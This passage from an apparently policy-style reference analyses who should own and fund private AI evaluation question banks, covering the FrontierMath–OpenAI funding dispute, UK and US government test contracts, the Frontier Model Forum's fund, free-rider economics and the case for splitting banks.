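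Evaluators could also need more writers as models improve. If each writer produces ten drafts a year and half the drafts are usable, 1,000 writers can supply the shared forms. If only 20% of drafts are too hard for current models and reviewers accept 80% of those, the evaluator would need 31,250 drafts a year and more than 3,100 writers.

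## Who should own the questions and pay for new ones?

Someone has to keep paying the annual cost, which has a central estimate of $10.8 million. A developer could commission its own questions, an independent evaluator or a government institute could hold them, or several developers could fund one shared bank. The table gives this reference's own judgement of each arrangement.

| Owner | Independence | Security | Incentive to keep paying | Access to cleared experts |
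|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | Weak: the company grades itself | Few outsiders see the items, but the developer can read the answers | Strong for research, weak when results could delay a release | Limited |
| Independent evaluator | Strong, unless developers supply most of its income | Depends on a small staff and its suppliers | Strong, but income is uncertain | Limited |
| Government institute | Strong towards developers, weaker towards politicians | Can use classified computers | Changes with budgets and leaders | Best |
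| Several developers together | Depends on who controls the bank | One breach affects everyone | Weak: each can leave the bill to the others | Limited |

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The best-documented dispute over ownership concerns FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of mathematics problems. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot, and Epoch AI approached several possible funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (January 2025) sets out the terms. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for 50 problems that it would receive without solutions. Epoch AI may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else.

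The mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath's problems signed nondisclosure agreements and were told not to email about the problems or use common online editing tools, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Many of them did not know that an AI company was paying. The first version of the FrontierMath paper, in November 2024, did not mention OpenAI. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25% on FrontierMath, and a revised version of the paper thanked the company the same day.

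After the post appeared in January, Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised. He said that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from naming its funder or revealing OpenAI's access until around the o3 launch, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. But Epoch AI later acknowledged that the contract had allowed it to tell the writers that an AI company was sponsoring the work. It had told some of them, without naming the company.

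Besiroglu also described a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. One of the writers replied that even a written promise would not be very reassuring, because outsiders might have no way to check it and people often train on test data without noticing. Other readers pointed out that a developer can exploit a test without training on it, by testing many small experimental models on the problems and keeping whatever changes raise the score. OpenAI's rivals could not do this. Some readers thought the harm was small, since OpenAI already had plenty of hard problems. Others objected that writers who hoped to build a warning system for dangerous AI might have sped up its development instead. Fortune (2025) reported that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the public presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful".

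Epoch AI could not settle the matter quickly because the 50-problem set was unfinished. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported the score accurately but wrote that Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" until it had run its own test, according to The Decoder. That April, Epoch AI's results for o3 were below OpenAI's 25% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). The lower score does not prove that OpenAI trained on the problems, since a different version of the model or less computing power could also explain it.

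Fifty problems are too few for a sensitive check. For a model that scores around 25%, the gap between its scores on the 50 problems and on the other 250 would have to exceed 13 percentage points to be statistically significant. OpenAI also receives the text of the 50 problems, so it could pay mathematicians to solve them.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they begin, and to disclose both publicly. It now does some of this on its FrontierMath pages, where it discloses that OpenAI supports the project and has exclusive access to part of the set, and links to a conflict-of-interest statement. Disclosure has improved, but OpenAI still had that access in November 2026. The permission rule also makes errors harder to find. When Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems in 2026, it apparently would have needed OpenAI's consent to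 have an outside auditor check the commissioned ones.

### What governments have bought

In May 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, reported testing models on more than 600 private, expert-written questions in chemistry and biology.

The institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which publishes its contracts. DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* (2024) records a £400,000 purchase of chemistry and biology tests from the consulting firm Deloitte. DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025) records a second Deloitte contract, worth £950,000, for questions, rubrics, expert baselines, grading and support for human trials. That was about $1.2 million at the time, enough for roughly 550 items at $2,150 each if the institute had spent it all on items. However, the tender for this contract, DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024), describes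 a 12-month project and classifies it as non-recurring. It also limits the institute's biological research to peaceful applications, so a government question bank may not include direct questions about weapons.

The AI Security Institute has also paid others to design tests. DSIT (2025) lists a £2.3 million contract with the company Smarter Society to administer a fund for outside evaluations between October 2024 and March 2025. That winter, the institute also ran a bounty for tasks that measure how well AI agents work independently. It offered £100 to £200 per hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a typical successful task, plus £2,000 for computing to everyone who reached the building stage. At those rates, a typical task would take about 30 to 75 hours to develop.

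In July 2025 the institute hired Rethink Priorities UK for research and evaluations on cyberattacks and autonomous AI. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) lists a total of £5 million, twice the initial estimate, and 18 bidders, so suppliers of this kind of work are not scarce. The institute's Challenge Fund, which DSIT (2025) advertised that month, offers researchers £50,000 to £200,000 for work that can include evaluations.

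The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until the Trump administration adopted the term "super intelligence" for AI, a change covered in TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

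In August 2025 NIST signed agreements with five suppliers of chemical and biological tests, including SecureBio, Deloitte and the research contractor Battelle. NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) gives a total ceiling of $3 million over one year, with options for four more years, and Signature Science (2025), another of the five suppliers, confirms the ceiling. NIST can place orders as it needs them and does not have to spend the full amount. Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA* lists one order, placed with SecureBio in October 2025 for $331,800, which would pay for about 154 items at the worked example's price. For cyber tests, HigherGov (2025) lists a one-year order with the contractor Analygence worth up to $2.1 million, of which NIST had committed $813,700.

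Spread over five years, the $3 million ceiling would pay for about 280 chemical and biological items a year. The cheapest policy in the previous section, reusing a question bank, requires 500 a year for those two subjects. NIST could order more elsewhere, but the published agreements fall well short of what even that policy requires.

A government owner can reach experts others can't. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes work with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and with intelligence agencies, although the centre's evaluations are unclassified. The page also lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" among the centre's tasks. An institute with that task may be independent of any one company, but it is not neutral between American developers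 and their foreign critics.

The centre's leadership and staffing have also been unsettled. Its director resigned in July 2026 after three months, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026), a Chinese-language report based on Reuters. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists a chemistry and biology team that builds and runs tests, but no team was hiring at the end of September. Money can be uncertain too, as NIST warned bidders before signing the 2025 agreements that it might cancel the purchase if it could not get approvals under a presidential cost-cutting order.

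### Pooled money from developers

The Frontier Model Forum runs the closest thing to a common fund, the AI Safety Fund. Its *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* reports more than $10 million in funding from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. That would cover roughly one year of shared forms, but the fund also supports work other than question writing. Besides SecureBio's virology test, it paid for a framework for testing models on bacterial threats, according to the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists further evaluation projects by SecureBio and FutureHouse, along with work on detecting scheming models and dangerous proteins.

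The nonprofit Meridian Institute administered the fund independently until it announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum has managed the money directly since then, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The developers' industry body now runs a fund that pays for tests of their models. Grantees can still do honest work, but an evaluator that hopes for another grant has a reason to avoid offending its funders.

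The MLCommons consortium shows how a shared bank could work. It keeps AILuminate's reserve prompts, and AVERI used some of them in the enclave pilot.

### Why developers might underpay and overuse

Suppose a trustworthy shared bank is worth $4 million a year to each of five developers, because customers and regulators believe the results. The benefits add up to $20 million, nearly twice the $10.8 million cost. If all five pay equally, each comes out about $1.8 million ahead. But this arrangement has a free-rider problem, because a developer that refuses to pay while the others carry on still gets the full $4 million benefit. The other four would then pay $2.7 million each, and each of them would also gain by leaving if the others stayed. No developer would fund the bank alone, because it would pay $10.8 million for a $4 million benefit.

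Excluding companies that don't pay is the usual remedy for free-riding, but it works badly for a safety test because the public still needs to know whether those companies' models are dangerous. The evaluator would be refusing to test the companies least willing to cooperate.

A shared question bank can also suffer from overuse. Each test on a developer's own servers exposes fresh questions. The developer loses little, but everyone who relies on its later scores loses some confidence in them. If the developer's copy leaks, its rivals' scores also become less trustworthy. A developer that pays nothing for replacements has little reason to use fewer questions.

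### Would a fee per evaluation work?

Exam boards recover the cost of questions through fees, at $9 to $15 per taker in the earlier GMAT example. This works because business schools ask for a score and the board doesn't depend on any single taker for its income. But fees don't guarantee a good supply of questions. The College Board charged SAT takers and still reused test forms it knew had leaked.

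For AI models, shared forms would cost $538,000 per release tested. A leading developer could afford that, but a small company or university laboratory probably could not. The fee also depends on how many developers take part, because the evaluator has to write the same forms for three developers as for five. If two of the five drop out, the fee for each of the remaining 12 tests rises to about $896,000, which could cause another developer to leave.

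A flat fee per evaluation would also discourage useful testing, such as running the same test form on several snapshots of a model, which should be cheap because it uses few new questions. Unlike an exam board, an evaluator with five customers gets about a fifth of its income from each, so publishing a result that one of them dislikes is risky.

Charging separately for writing and exposure would be better. Developers would pay a yearly subscription, scaled to their size, to cover new items, and a smaller charge each time they receive a fresh form. Suppose, to invent a figure, that each test on a developer's servers has a 2% chance of a leak that ruins the whole round's items. The 1,250 items cost $2.7 million to write, so the expected damage is about $54,000 per test. The evaluator could waive the charge for fresh forms when tests run in a secure enclave. A government would have to make the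 subscription compulsory to stop free riding, and someone other than the evaluator would have to collect it to protect the evaluator's independence.

### The case against a single shared bank

A single question bank avoids the expense of having several organisations write similar questions, and it gives every model the same test. But one breach could spoil every developer's tests, and the thief would get checked answers on all five kinds of risk.

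Its mistakes would spread just as widely. If the content plan leaves out an important step in making a weapon, no developer's model gets tested on that step. Every developer would also have a reason to tune its models to the same style of question, which would cause the distributional contamination described earlier. Export controls could make it hard to include Chinese developers, even though they release many of the strongest open models.

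Owners of separate question banks can limit the loss of comparability by running the same old downloadable models on each bank and using the results to link their scores. Two independent evaluators could each write 125 items per area for every round instead of one writing 250, but costs such as legal advice and secure computers would roughly double.

If each bank has a 5% chance of a serious breach in a year and the breaches are independent, the chance of losing everything falls from 5% to 0.25%, but the chance of losing at least half rises to nearly 10%. If one bank were lost, the surviving 125 items would still give a score with a margin of error of about nine points, compared with six for a full form. In practice the breaches would not be fully independent, because evaluators use many of the same software suppliers and hire the same specialists. Deloitte has contracts with both governments,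 and SecureBio works for NIST, receives money from the developers' fund and licenses tests to AI companies. Two owners would need separate writers and suppliers to get the full benefit of splitting the bank.

A government institute could add the small classified set suggested earlier. If a model's improvement over older models were much larger on the evaluators' questions than on the government's, the institute would have reason to look for a leak. Because the government set would only be a check on the other two sets, a change of minister or a cancelled contract would not stop routine testing.
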